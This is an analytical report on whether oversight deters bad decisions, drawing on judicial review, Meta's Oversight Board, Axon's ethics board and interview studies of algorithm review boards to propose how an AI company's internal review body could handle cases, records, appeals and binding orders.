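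Thomas McGarity, one of the best-known proponents of this view, wrote in 1992 that agencies were constantly "looking over their shoulders" at the courts as they prepared documents and answered public comments. If he is right, the prospect of review makes agencies much more careful, possibly so careful that useful rules arrive late or not at all.

The usual example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that severe defeats in court in the early 1970s led it to back away from writing new safety standards. They say it issued most of its standards before 1974 and no new ones after 1976, and turned instead to recalling defective vehicles, which courts were less likely to block. If they are right, this is a clear case of displacement.

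Coglianese doubts that agencies retreated at all. The collected federal regulations grew from 72,740 pages in 1976 to 132,112 in 1996. Car safety rules grew even faster over the same period, from 218 pages to 484. The cost of complying with them also rose, from at most about $200 per car before the agency's defeats to nearly $900 in 1984.

These figures make it hard to believe that the agency stopped regulating, but they don't disprove ossification. The additional pages could come from amendments to old standards, so Mashaw and Harfst might still be right that there were few new standards. A nervous agency might also write longer rules to cover every objection. Nobody knows how many pages the agency would have produced if it had never lost in court. Coglianese himself argues that research on administrative law needs to make this kind of comparison, and that scholars had rarely attempted it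 for judicial review.

Agencies have also tried to avoid lawsuits by negotiating rules in advance with the groups concerned. Coglianese reports that negotiated rules took as long to write as others and that people challenged them in court more often. Agencies may have chosen to negotiate their most controversial rules, so the negotiations did not necessarily cause the challenges. Still, the results give an AI company little reason to assume that consulting the groups concerned beforehand will reduce its review body's workload.

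For such a company, the dispute matters most when the body reviews policies as well as individual changes. If it often rejects general rules, such as a standard procedure for raising filter thresholds, managers might stop writing them and let each team decide case by case. The company would then have more routine decisions and fewer standards for judging them. The evidence that this happened in car safety regulation is disputed, but the risk seems real enough for a body to be more patient with an imperfect policy than with an imperfect prompt edit. For example, it could keep the policy in force while managers revise it.

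### Whose lawsuits agencies have reason to fear

How often courts review rules is less clear than the debate about ossification suggests. According to one article that Coglianese quotes, over 80% of the Environmental Protection Agency's regulations end up in court. Wagner (2012), in *Revisiting the impact of judicial review on agency rulemakings*, examined all 90 of the agency's rules on toxic air pollution and found that courts had reviewed only 8% of them, or about seven. She counted cases that reached a judgment, so lawsuits that the parties settled or dropped may explain part of the gap.

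Environmental and other public interest groups won almost all the cases they brought, but their victories had little practical effect, at least by the time of the study. For most of the rules that courts had struck down, the agency ignored the ruling or interpreted it narrowly, and had not issued a replacement. It also seems to have taken little notice of these rulings when it wrote other rules.

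This is hard to reconcile with a general fear of the courts, because an agency that can lose and carry on much as before has no obvious reason to spend years protecting its next rule. Wagner suggests that whether an agency fears a lawsuit may depend on who is threatening to sue. Regulated companies can afford long and expensive litigation, so an agency may give way to them in advance. Public interest groups took no part in most of the 90 rules, so the agency had little reason to worry about them while drafting those rules.

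If Wagner is right, the prospect of review changed decisions that no court examined, but in favour of industry. She presents this only as a possibility. The agency might also have listened to industry because companies knew more about their own factories, or because politicians pressed it to.

When review relies on complaints, the prospect of it therefore pushes officials towards decisions that favour people who can complain. At an AI company, these would usually be product teams rather than the users whom a loose filter might harm. A company could check for this effect by comparing the thresholds that teams choose before and after the review body opens.

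## What corporate review boards' records and staff interviews show

Meta's Oversight Board also relies on complaints. It judges whether Meta was right to remove or leave up a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta created the board, pays for it and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts, so it is probably the closest private example of a small body overseeing a vast number of routine decisions. The board has corrected some of Meta's decisions on posts and helped change some of its rules. But neither the board nor Meta appears to have published evidence that staff moderate posts more carefully because the board might review their decisions. Interviews with staff at organisations that have internal review boards don't provide this evidence either.

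### One decision for every 8,600 appeals

Users sent the Oversight Board 558,227 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and Meta referred another eight cases, according to the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, though a decision can cover more than one post.

Meta receives far more appeals than its Oversight Board does. In February 2024 alone, Meta received over 7 million appeals about posts it had removed as hateful conduct, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's report on its first five years. That is more than 12 times the number of appeals the board received in all of 2024 under all of Meta's rules combined.

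In the earlier example of 2,000 configuration changes, a reviewer found 80% of faults and an adverse finding delayed a team by 30 days. If a moderator faced the same penalty at odds of one in 8,600, the expected loss from a careless decision would be slightly more than a minute of working time. The real figure is probably lower, because the board rules on Meta's decision and doesn't single out the moderator who made it. Software also makes many of the decisions, and the prospect of review can't deter it.

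The board probably has more influence on the people who write Meta's rules and set the software's thresholds than on those who decide about individual posts. Five rules, led by the one on bullying and harassment, accounted for 81% of users' appeals to restore posts in 2024. The board makes 65 decisions a year, so the manager responsible for one of those rules can reasonably expect the board to examine it before long, even though almost no individual post will reach the board. An AI company's review body might similarly have little influence on an engineer who makes one of 500 small changes to a filter, but more on the person responsible for the filter.

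Meta often reverses its decision once the board selects a case. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the board issues these when Meta changes its mind about a post after the board has selected the case. Many of the original decisions were therefore mistakes that Meta could recognise on a second look. But Meta knew which cases the board had selected, so its behaviour in them is poor evidence of how it treats other cases.

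The annual report does not give the share of Meta's decisions that the board overturned. Such a figure would be easy to misread because the board chooses its cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) illustrates the problem. The centre settles disputes between social media platforms and users in the EU, and it received more than 24,000 of them in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform 59% of the time where it could see the content, and 52% for posts that a platform had removed.

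Platforms could still be right about nearly everything they remove. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 1% of the removals are mistakes. If 100 of the 10,000 users with a valid grievance complain, and so do 92 of the other 990,000, the centre will find a mistake in 52% of the cases. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

### How many recommendations Meta has followed

The board also makes recommendations about Meta's rules and systems, including 48 in 2024. Meta must respond publicly to each one within 60 days, but it can refuse to follow them. Estimates of the share it has followed range from a fifth to four fifths. The highest estimate comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, and the others come from the board's annual report.

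| What the figure counts | Share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 of 317 (19%) | Oversight Board, August 2025 |
| Published information shows full or partial implementation | 107 of 317 (34%) | Oversight Board, August 2025 |
| Implemented, in progress, or something Meta says it already does | 74% of 317 | Oversight Board, August 2025 |
| Meta has committed to implementing it or exploring whether it can | 80% of 326 | Meta, end of 2025 |

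The board's five-year report, from December 2025, states simply that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations. This is much more generous than the board's own table from four months earlier, in which 89 recommendations were still in progress and another 47 depended on Meta's word. (The table also doesn't quite match its headline. Its rows add up to 315 recommendations, and the categories behind the 74% figure come to 77%.)

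An outsider could verify that Meta at least partly implemented about a third of the board's recommendations. The true share may be higher, since Meta could have changed its private instructions to moderators without publishing proof. The number of recommendations with published proof of at least partial implementation also rose by 32 in a year. However, both organizations have a reason to prefer the larger figures, because the board wants to show that it has influence and Meta wants to show that it listens.

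Counting recommendations also gives a small change the same weight as a large one. The board asked Meta to regularly publish the data it uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rule on violence and incitement, but Meta has not done so. This data would help outsiders learn whether everyday moderation is improving, which even many smaller changes to notices and labels would not show.

### From one post to everyday moderation

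The best evidence is for the Oversight Board's effect on the individual posts it rules on. In June 2026 the board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated, sexualised video of a real woman. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* reports that two users had complained about the video and that Meta had rejected an appeal. When the board raised the case, Meta restricted the video to adults but still thought it could stay up. The board says Meta has kept its promise to follow such rulings, and other people can often check this by looking for the post. But these rulings only correct decisions Meta has already made, and they cover only a few dozen cases a year.

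Meta keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its software removes any copy that appears later. If a reviewer adds something by mistake, the software can repeat the error thousands or millions of times. Meta wrongly removed a cartoon about police violence in Colombia this way. After the Oversight Board objected in 2022, Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and a way to detect entries that were causing many wrongful removals.

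Correcting one entry can therefore protect many posts without making any moderator more careful. An AI company would get a similar benefit from correcting a filter that several products share. The mechanism is well documented, but the board does not say how many posts Meta restored or spared this way, and outsiders can't inspect the banks.

**Rules and systems.** The board has published several figures for the effects of its recommendations on other posts:

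- Instagram posts with an Iranian protest slogan against Ali Khamenei rose by 29% after Meta agreed that it was political rhetoric and not a threat.
- Over 28 days in 2023, Meta sent about 1,000 additional posts related to breast cancer to human reviewers instead of simply removing them.
- Over three months from December 2024, Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that raised awareness of sexual harassment or abuse and met a new exception.
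- Meta cut the time it took to resolve most cases in "cross-check", its system of extra reviews for prominent users, by 96% between late 2022 and early 2023.

Most of these numbers come from Meta. The board's data team produced a figure that outsiders could more easily reproduce, using a database that Meta opens to researchers. The team examined posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr". Under an earlier rule, Meta had removed many posts that used the word about people it considered dangerous, whether or not the posts praised anyone. After Meta relaxed the rule, the daily number of posts with the word and more than 50,000 views was 19.5% higher than before.

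The count compares March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025 and has no comparison group. Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in late September 2024 and the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in mid-October, which alone may have led people to write about martyrs more often. The cross-check figure has a similar weakness, since a whistleblower had already exposed the system and Meta had good reason to improve it whatever the board recommended.

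Even if the board caused all of these changes, most of them would show people following a rule rather than anticipating the board's review. Moderators applied the new policy on "shaheed" because it was Meta's policy, and they could have done so without thinking about the board. Meta's staff would be anticipating review if, for example, they corrected a rule on nudity because the board had just criticised a similar mistake in the rule on hate speech. Meta could look for this by comparing error rates under rules that the board seemed likely to examine next with error rates under its other rules.

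The board has given the most striking evidence against a broad effect. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections. Meta had removed accounts belonging to the No Kings protest movement in the United States and had wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The board thought that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the first error and that an expert team should have reviewed the second. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

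Two failures aren't enough to show that moderation in general has got worse. But staff have the most reason to expect the board's attention when they handle prominent political accounts shortly before an election, and the board had repeatedly warned about such mistakes. If expecting a review doesn't prevent errors there, it seems unlikely to prevent them when staff moderate ordinary users' posts. However, if Meta is right about the glitches, these may have been honest mistakes, which are harder to deter.

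These failures also cast doubt on the count of implemented recommendations. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta for a way to measure how well it protects elections. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had created an eight-pillar framework, and the board called this a positive step. Sixteen months later, the board said Meta still had no public measures of how effective its enforcement was.

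### Who decides what the board can examine

There is a reasonable case that the Oversight Board has changed Meta. The company now labels AI-generated content, tells users which rule they have broken, and lets many first-time offenders avoid a penalty by completing a short course, which nearly 3 million people started in three months. Writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) says the board's impact "extended far beyond individual case decisions". Meta might have made some of these changes anyway, but the board had publicly asked for them first, so it is less likely that they are all coincidence.

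The case against the Oversight Board having much influence is that Meta can make much larger changes without it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended fact-checking in the United States and eased restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He said earlier efforts had led to "too much censorship". The board criticised the changes that April as hasty, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Meta went ahead without adopting the board's recommendations, according to a report by the news agency AFP in Noticias RCN, *Meta admite avances, pero también frustraciones con su ‘corte de contenidos’*. AFP was one of the fact-checkers that Meta dropped, so it had an interest in the dispute.

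The board could still rule on posts under the new policies, and MLex's *Meta’s policy changes reflected in new user appeal cases, Oversight Board says* describes 11 cases as the first such rulings. But winning an appeal about a post would not bring back the fact-checkers. Meta employees could also see that their leaders did not need the board's agreement for a change far larger than anything in its usual caseload. A manager who followed the board's advice mainly to avoid criticism would have had less reason to continue.

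Meta was more willing to consult the board about the next step. It asked for advice on extending Community Notes, in which users add context to other people's posts, beyond the United States. By September 2026 it planned to test the system in 16 Latin American countries, and the board saw advantages for free expression but also warned of risks, according to FinanzNachrichten.de's *Meta* (2026). The criticism of 2025 may have made Meta more careful, or Meta may have found a question on which it was comfortable taking advice.

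Meta also has a large say in which decisions the board can review. For its first five years the board mostly dealt with individual posts, although users often complained that Meta had disabled their whole account. The board took its first case about such a ban in 2026, as a pilot that Meta referred. The account's owner had 70,000 followers and had posted threats against a journalist. The board upheld the ban but found the process opaque and inconsistent, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza*. The board received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said that Meta had given them no explanation or chance to appeal.

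A company that chooses its review body's first case in a new area will be tempted to pick one it expects to win. Meta did win on the ban, but the review body also criticized its procedures, so choosing the first case did not let Meta control the result.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust and can't take back committed money over a ruling it dislikes, but the trust doesn't oblige it to commit more. According to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, the newsletter Platformer reported in the spring of 2026 that Meta was considering whether to stop funding the board. In May Meta provided another $13 million, enough to keep the board running through 2028.

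Five months later, the board harshly criticized Meta's handling of elections, so there is no obvious sign that it softened its criticism to survive, as a board in this position might. But Meta's staff may care more about whether the board will last than about how willing it is to criticize the company. If they think it could disappear in two years, they have less reason to build their work around its standards.

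The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* summarises an essay arguing that the board's wish for influence led it to favour consensus and simplicity, and that the result was a missed opportunity. Simple rulings are easier for staff to predict but give less help with difficult cases, where staff need it most.

### Resignation and publicity at Axon

The Oversight Board has only advisory power on policy questions. Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, gave its AI ethics board no binding power at all. Axon still agreed when the board recommended in 2019 against putting facial recognition on body cameras.

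Three years later the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then publicly proposed putting such drones in schools, which went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned in June 2022, and Smith paused the project.

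The members' private objections had failed to prevent the announcement, and Smith changed course only when the dispute was public. Public criticism might have been enough to stop the drones without the resignations, since many people outside the company had also attacked the idea and Smith announced the pause at almost the same time as the members left.

Resignation is also a poor way to influence routine decisions. A member can resign only once, and then loses access to the company's plans. Nobody would resign over a camera's default settings, so the threat doesn't influence the staff who choose them. The threat of resignation could still make executives hesitate before a dramatic announcement if they expect the departures to become news.

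A company's agreement with its advisory board may also be temporary. In December 2025, six years after Axon's board advised against facial recognition on body cameras, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that use it. Axon could argue that the technology had improved, but because no rule bound it to the board's advice, it could decide for itself when that advice no longer applied.

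### What people with internal review boards say

Meta and Axon each set up a board of outsiders. Ordinary in-house boards are harder to study because organisations rarely publish their records. In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort tried to learn about in-house boards by interviewing 17 people who worked with AI or data science. They held the interviews between July and September 2023 and chose people with technical jobs over senior managers. Eight interviewees worked in industry and three each in universities, government and nonprofits.

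Eight of the 17, including everyone in health care and finance, had what the researchers call an algorithm review board, a committee that oversees how an organisation develops and uses algorithms. Five of the eight boards could stop a project, but the only one at a technology company could not. It reviewed documentation before a release, and its members had not yet decided how to measure its success. This board is the most like one at an AI developer, and it seems to have been among the weakest.

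Nearly everyone with a board struggled to say whether it worked. To measure success, some boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools. One tracked problems caught before deployment, another tracked findings that teams had failed to resolve on time, and a third treated the absence of public failures as success. Nobody said what level would be good enough on any of these measures.

None of these measures covers decisions the board did not examine. A count of overdue findings can help show whether teams act on criticism, but not whether other teams avoided the same fault. If no failures have become public, outsiders may simply not have noticed them. This difficulty also matters for the reviewers' jobs. Several interviewees feared that companies would dismiss responsible AI staff early in a downturn because it is hard to show which problems they prevented.

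Six people named support from leaders as a condition for success, and three of them considered it the most important one. Leaders who cared provided staff, money and attention. The researchers paraphrased one interviewee as saying, "If your boss cares, you care." This fits the fourth condition for a deterrent effect, that staff expect an adverse finding to have bad consequences for them. Staff can ignore a committee's criticism much more easily if the person who decides promotions ignores it too.

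Leaders also have a strong reason to lose interest. Thirteen of the 17 mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people thought review lost money because it slowed development. Only two, from finance and health care, said their organisations would not compromise even when review was expensive.

The most common answer, given by ten people, was that review worked best when it was part of something the organisation already did. Banks, for example, already had officers who examined the risks of financial models. Adding AI to these officers' work gave the new board trained reviewers and procedures that staff knew. Staff there may also already expect questions about their work. A technology company with no similar tradition would have to create that expectation as well as the board.

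This could explain why the boards in finance and health care appeared stronger, but the interviews can't separate a board's effect from that of its surroundings. A bank with a strict regulator might be careful with its algorithms even without a review board. An AI company that set up the same kind of board without such a regulator could benefit much less.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more impactful approaches to governing AI inside organisations. Their evidence is mainly that interviewees with boards valued them and most without one liked the idea. The study did not compare the quality of decisions with and without a board, so the interviews can't show whether boards deter bad decisions. The researchers also recruited some participants at a conference on fairness and accountability, where people are probably more sympathetic to boards than the average engineer.

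Four of the eight boards reviewed every algorithm, so the care teams took with new ones doesn't show how they behave when review is only possible. Small changes made after approval would be more relevant. Seven interviewees said that monitoring AI already in use was a challenge, which suggests that such changes often went unnoticed.

Even staff who don't want to flatter the board may misjudge its effect. An engineer who runs an extra test may not know whether she did it because of the board, her manager or her own standards. She may also remember the one time she worried about a review and forget the 30 times she didn't.

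One board required developers to present their algorithms at a meeting open to the organisation's other data scientists. Presenting openly could make an adverse finding more embarrassing, and it would let colleagues learn what the board asks. Another board dropped its presentations because they had become too burdensome and hard to schedule. The researchers did not measure whether developers prepared less carefully afterwards.

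### Asking staff about review

A survey inside an AI company could provide better evidence if it asked about particular decisions. A general question like "Does the review body make you more careful?" encourages people to say yes out of politeness. A more informative survey would ask an engineer whether she thought anyone might review her last three configuration changes, what she tested, and whether she altered or dropped anything as a result. It could also ask her to estimate the review rate.

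Hadley and colleagues interviewed 17 of the 35 people they contacted. That response rate is respectable for interviews but would leave a survey's results very uncertain. Suppose a company surveys 200 engineers, 100 answer, and 80 of those say they expect review. The share of all 200 who expect review could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on the people who didn't answer. Engineers who regard the review body as pointless may be the least likely to respond.

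Some engineers will worry about who reads their interview answers, especially if they admit to skipping a test. An outside researcher could collect the answers and match them to the company's records of changes and tests without giving managers any names. If engineers who said they expected review had run no more tests than comparable colleagues who did not expect it, their answers would be weak evidence that the review body had changed anything.

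## Choosing cases, hearing appeals and ordering remedies

An engineer can't estimate how likely a reviewer is to examine her work unless she knows how the review body chooses its cases. The Administrative Court of England and Wales is open to almost anyone with a real stake in a public decision, but it holds few full hearings because its judges turn most claims away first. An AI company could screen claims the same way, in days instead of months. It would also have to look for bad decisions that nobody complains about, which the court does not do. The company should let staff and outsiders contest an approval as easily as a product team can contest a refusal, or the body's mistakes will mostly favour release.

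### One claim in the Administrative Court

Suppose a council stops paying for a disabled man's night-time carer, and he thinks it ignored its own assessment of his needs. The Administrative Court's *Admin Court Judicial Review Guide* (2022) sets out what he must do before a judge will hear his case.

He first needs standing, which means a sufficient interest in the decision, and he has it because he is losing the carer. A charity with expertise in disability might also qualify if it sued in the public interest, but the court can turn it away if he is better placed to bring the claim. In one case, the court held that a teacher could not challenge a decision about a child she did not teach.

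A person challenging a council's decision must start promptly, and no later than three months after the decision. The limit runs from the date of the decision, even if the person hears about it weeks later. Some decisions have shorter limits, such as six weeks for planning permission.

Judicial review is a last resort. A person challenging a council's decision should generally first use the council's complaints procedure or appeal, if there is an adequate one. He should then write to the council, which normally gets 14 days to reply. Some disputes end when the council agrees to reconsider, since that usually leaves nothing for a judge to decide. The court may still hear such a claim in exceptional circumstances, for instance where many similar cases are waiting.

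If the council doesn't change its decision, he files his claim. According to Capsticks' *Judicial Review*, the council then has 21 days to summarise its defence, and he has seven days to answer. The two sides can't extend either deadline by agreement.

Next he needs a judge's permission to continue. Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, gives the test as an "arguable ground for judicial review that has a realistic prospect of success". The judge must normally also refuse permission if the error is highly unlikely to have made a substantial difference. So if the assessment plainly gave the man no claim to a night-time carer, the judge would normally refuse permission even though the council had failed to read it. A claimant refused permission on the written papers can ask again at an oral hearing.

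At the full hearing, a judge, usually sitting alone, decides whether the council acted lawfully. If it didn't, the judge will typically cancel the decision and order the council to decide again. The council could still withdraw the carer after reading the assessment properly, although councils in this position often change their minds.

The Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly October to December 2025* shows how many claims reached each stage. Smulian's *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026) gives the same counts for spring 2026.

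| Stage | Claims made in 2025 | Claims made in April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 3,700 | 1,300 |
| Permission granted, at least in part | 320 | 53 |
| Permission refused | 920 | 130 |
| Eligible for a final hearing | 360 | 54 |
| Final hearing held so far | 100 | 2 |
| Average time from application to permission decision | 90 days | 39 days |

Judges granted permission in about a quarter of the 2025 cases where they had ruled on it. They found 190 claims totally without merit. Asking again at an oral hearing had reversed only 35 of the 920 refusals. Of the 100 cases that reached a final hearing, claimants won 23 and public bodies won 18. The Ministry's bulletin does not give a winner for the rest.

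These figures will change, because 58% of the 2025 claims were still open when the Ministry counted them. The 39-day average for the first quarter of 2026 leaves out the slowest claims, which had not yet reached a decision, so it doesn't show that the court has become faster. Only 209 of that quarter's 1,305 applications reached the permission stage before the quarter ended (Legal Futures, 2026). Demand is also rising. *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports a total of 1,328 for April–June, the highest since 2012.

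Reading a short file takes much less time than holding a hearing, so the permission stage lets a few judges deal with thousands of claims. But the judges still see only the decisions that somebody challenges.

### Merits review in Australia

If the council had read the assessment and reached a lawful but unwise decision, an English judge would have to let it stand. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal has wider powers over many kinds of federal decision, including those about visas, pensions and disability support. Its members look at the facts afresh, decide what the correct or preferable decision would be, and can confirm the original decision, vary it, replace it or send it back. A tribunal with these powers could itself restore the carer.

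Merits review would settle disputes at an AI company faster, because a body that disagreed with a filter threshold could choose another itself. But its members would have to understand the filter as well as the team that built it does, so every case would take longer to review. The team could also blame the body if the new threshold failed.

A replacement threshold also helps with only one filter, whereas every other team can learn from a ruling that the team should have tested the filter in Spanish. The English approach therefore seems better in most cases. The main exception is an emergency, when the body needs the power to restore an earlier setting at once.

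### What happens when reviewers have too many cases

Overworked reviewers can refuse cases, let a queue build up or examine each case less closely. The last of these is the hardest to notice. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found signs of it in two American federal appeals courts.

In February 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 immigration cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of his department, began deciding cases much faster, and tens of thousands of people who lost appealed to the federal courts. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth, which covers the western states. Both courts' caseloads rose by more than 40%.

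Huang looked at civil cases unrelated to immigration, such as copyright and civil rights disputes. The two appeals courts flooded with immigration cases began to overturn trial judges' rulings in these civil cases less often, while the rate in other appeals courts stayed roughly flat. Immigration appeals go straight from the agency to the appeals courts, so the surge can't have changed how trial judges handled civil cases.

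An earlier shortage of judges on the Second Circuit provides a second test. By early 1998, five of the court's 13 seats were vacant. Its reversals fell during the shortage and recovered sharply after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics is unlikely to explain both the fall and the recovery, because the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

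The fall and recovery were also too quick for changes in legal doctrine to explain them. The number of civil appeals didn't change abruptly, so would-be appellants don't seem to have noticed. Huang doesn't claim that the earlier level of scrutiny was right, and the errors that busy judges stopped correcting may all have been trivial. But the chance of winning an appeal apparently came to depend on how many immigration cases the court had.

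In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) examined the reverse question of whether courts overturn more rulings after they gain judges. The study covers more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts between 1970 and 2024. Each additional judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate, from a base of about 27%, but the rise was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.31 to +1.31). For a court that gained six judges, the interval would run from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8. A results table in the same paper gives a rise of about 0.3 points per judgeship, which is also not significant.

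This result is compatible with no effect and with quite a large one. Only four of the courts ever gained four or more judges at once. The database includes many unpublished opinions from some courts and none from others. Howell's software gave a different result from a human reading in about 14% of a sample of 100. New judges might also decide differently from the old ones for reasons unrelated to workload.

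Howell then tried to reproduce Huang's result for the Second Circuit. The pattern appeared clearly in the official data Huang had used, but not in Howell's own database. This suggests that Howell's study could have missed a real effect, so it hardly weakens Huang's finding. Still, Huang's evidence comes from only two courts, and it doesn't show that hiring more reviewers would restore scrutiny after it has declined.

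A review body should therefore limit how many cases it has open at once. When it reaches the limit, it can announce that it is refusing or delaying new cases. Staff may dislike that, but they will know about it, whereas they probably wouldn't notice if reviewers started skimming files. The body could also repeat a few reviews from its busiest month to check whether they were careful enough. In the earlier example of 2,000 configuration changes, a modest fall in the share of faults that reviewers found ended the deterrent effect.

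### What an AI company could copy

A minister who loses in the Administrative Court can't dismiss the judge, but no statute gives the members of a company's review body that protection, and the executives who set up the body can close it down. Google disbanded an outside AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members.

A contract is probably the best substitute. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit, with an agreement governing its relationship with the company. The agreement could give members a single fixed term, pay the budget in advance and allow dismissal only for a stated reason. Long terms have a drawback, because the field changes quickly and a reviewer's technical knowledge may be out of date after two years. The company could lend the board current engineers for a few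 months at a time and leave the decisions to the board's own members.

**Records.** Public bodies have a duty of candour towards the Administrative Court, and a judge can penalise a party who ignores an order. A company's review body has no such power, and the company will often have good reasons for secrecy, such as security and users' privacy. The company could avoid many disputes by giving reviewers standing access to the log of changes, test results and approvals, so they don't need to ask each team. Reviewers could read the most sensitive files on company premises.

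If a team still fails to produce a test result, the body can assume that the team never ran the test. This rule gives the team a reason to keep records and does not require a statute. The log must also preserve the model version, system prompt and filter settings in use at the time. AI systems change so often that reviewers may otherwise be unable to reproduce the behaviour described in a complaint.

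**Published reasons and precedent.** Other teams can learn from a ruling only if they can see it. Howell cites research by Manudeep Bhuller and Henrik Sigstad which found that Norwegian trial judges changed their behaviour after appeal courts reversed them, but those judges knew which of their decisions had been reversed. A company may not want to publish a filter's threshold, since that could help people evade the filter. It can usually publish the reasoning without the number and give its own staff the full version. A one-page ruling is enough for most configuration changes and won't delay the next case.

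Precedent is harder to copy from courts. A judge can rely on a ruling from the 1980s if the statute hasn't changed, but a precaution that one model needs may be pointless for its successor. Each ruling could therefore expire after a year, or when the company replaces the model, unless the review body renews it. A team could depart from a ruling sooner if it recorded why and told the body. Rulings about method, such as which users a test must cover, should last longer than rulings about particular thresholds.

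**Access for complainants.** Chatbot users rarely notice when a filter changes, so an AI company could open the log to all its staff and publish a short notice whenever it loosens an important safeguard. It could also accept complaints from research groups and charities with relevant expertise, much as the court does.

The usual time limit for judicial review would be a poor model, because it can run out before anyone outside the team has heard of the change. English procurement law has a better rule, which gives claimants 30 days from when they knew, or should have known, that they had grounds to sue.

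Wider access will also bring in weak complaints. A permission stage would remove many of them, and the body could treat a thousand identical complaints about a chatbot's tone as one case. English courts can make a civil restraint order against people who persistently bring hopeless claims, which requires them to get permission before they start another. A company would need to use anything similar sparingly, since a persistent employee may be right.

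**Binding orders.** Chambers' *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026* (2026) notes that judicial review may be available against private bodies that exercise sufficiently public functions. An AI company's internal committee seems unlikely to qualify, so it could not count on the Administrative Court to enforce its rulings. The company could instead promise that the committee's orders take effect automatically unless the chief executive overrules them in writing and sends the directors the reasons. It could also give the committee the technical means to undo a change, so that carrying out an urgent order does not depend on the team being criticised.

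Access to records is probably the first feature to copy. A body without it can't reliably tell a good decision from a bad one, so making its orders binding would only increase the effect of its mistakes.

### Appeals against refusals and approvals

A company is likely to create a route for appealing rejections first, because product teams whose changes fail a safety check will want one. Appeals against approvals have to come from someone else, such as a worried colleague or an outside researcher, who often gains nothing personally from winning.

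Suppose safety staff approve 100 changes and refuse another 100, and are wrong 10% of the time in each group, making ten bad approvals and ten needless refusals. The teams appeal all 100 refusals to a review body that is also wrong 10% of the time. It corrects nine of the ten needless refusals, but it also overturns nine of the 90 sound ones. The company ends up with 19 bad approvals and one needless refusal.

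The total number of errors is still 20, and the body has no bias in favour of release. The shift happens because it hears appeals from only one side. Even a perfect body would correct all ten needless refusals and leave the ten bad approvals in place. If objectors could also contest all 100 approvals, the imperfect body would leave ten errors of each kind. (These numbers are hypothetical, and in practice people on both sides would contest only some decisions.)

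The bias could grow over time. If a body hears only about refusals, it can rule that safety staff were too strict but never that they were too lenient, so staff learn from its precedents to approve more.

English planning law has a milder version of the same imbalance. When a council refuses planning permission, the developer can appeal to an inspector, who can grant it. Neighbours who object to a grant can't appeal on the merits and can only seek judicial review.

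An AI company should use the same test and deadlines for complaints as for product teams' appeals. Each side also needs to hear about the other's case. In judicial review, a neighbour who challenges a grant of planning permission must name the person who received it and serve that person with the claim. Outsiders can apply to give evidence or make arguments in somebody else's case. A review body could similarly notify the product team of any complaint, and appoint someone to speak for users when a team appeals against a refusal.

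If complaints suspended changes automatically, a rival team or a campaign group could use the second route to block every launch. An approval should therefore stay in force during a complaint unless the body finds a risk of serious harm. Most weak complaints would fail at the permission stage within a few days.

Employees also need protection from managers who resent being challenged. Schuett and colleagues propose that an ethics board act as a contact point for whistleblowers, and they stress that staff must know about this role and trust the board. The review body could protect employees who send tips by bringing the resulting cases in its own name. The product team could then answer the criticism without learning who made it, though a small team might still guess.

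### Published designs for review bodies

An ethics board of the kind Schuett and colleagues describe could receive tips, oversee individual releases, commission outside audits and, if the company gave it the power, delay or veto a deployment. It could also write a release strategy, for example requiring a company to start with a less capable version and release the full one only if no serious misuse appears. But Schuett and colleagues warn that part-time members may not have time to check a company's risk management properly. Reviewing hundreds of small changes would be at least as demanding.

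*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a permanent team, independent of senior management, that tests whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board. Many listed companies, especially in finance, already have such a team. Schuett calls it the third line, after the staff who build products and the specialists who support and challenge them.

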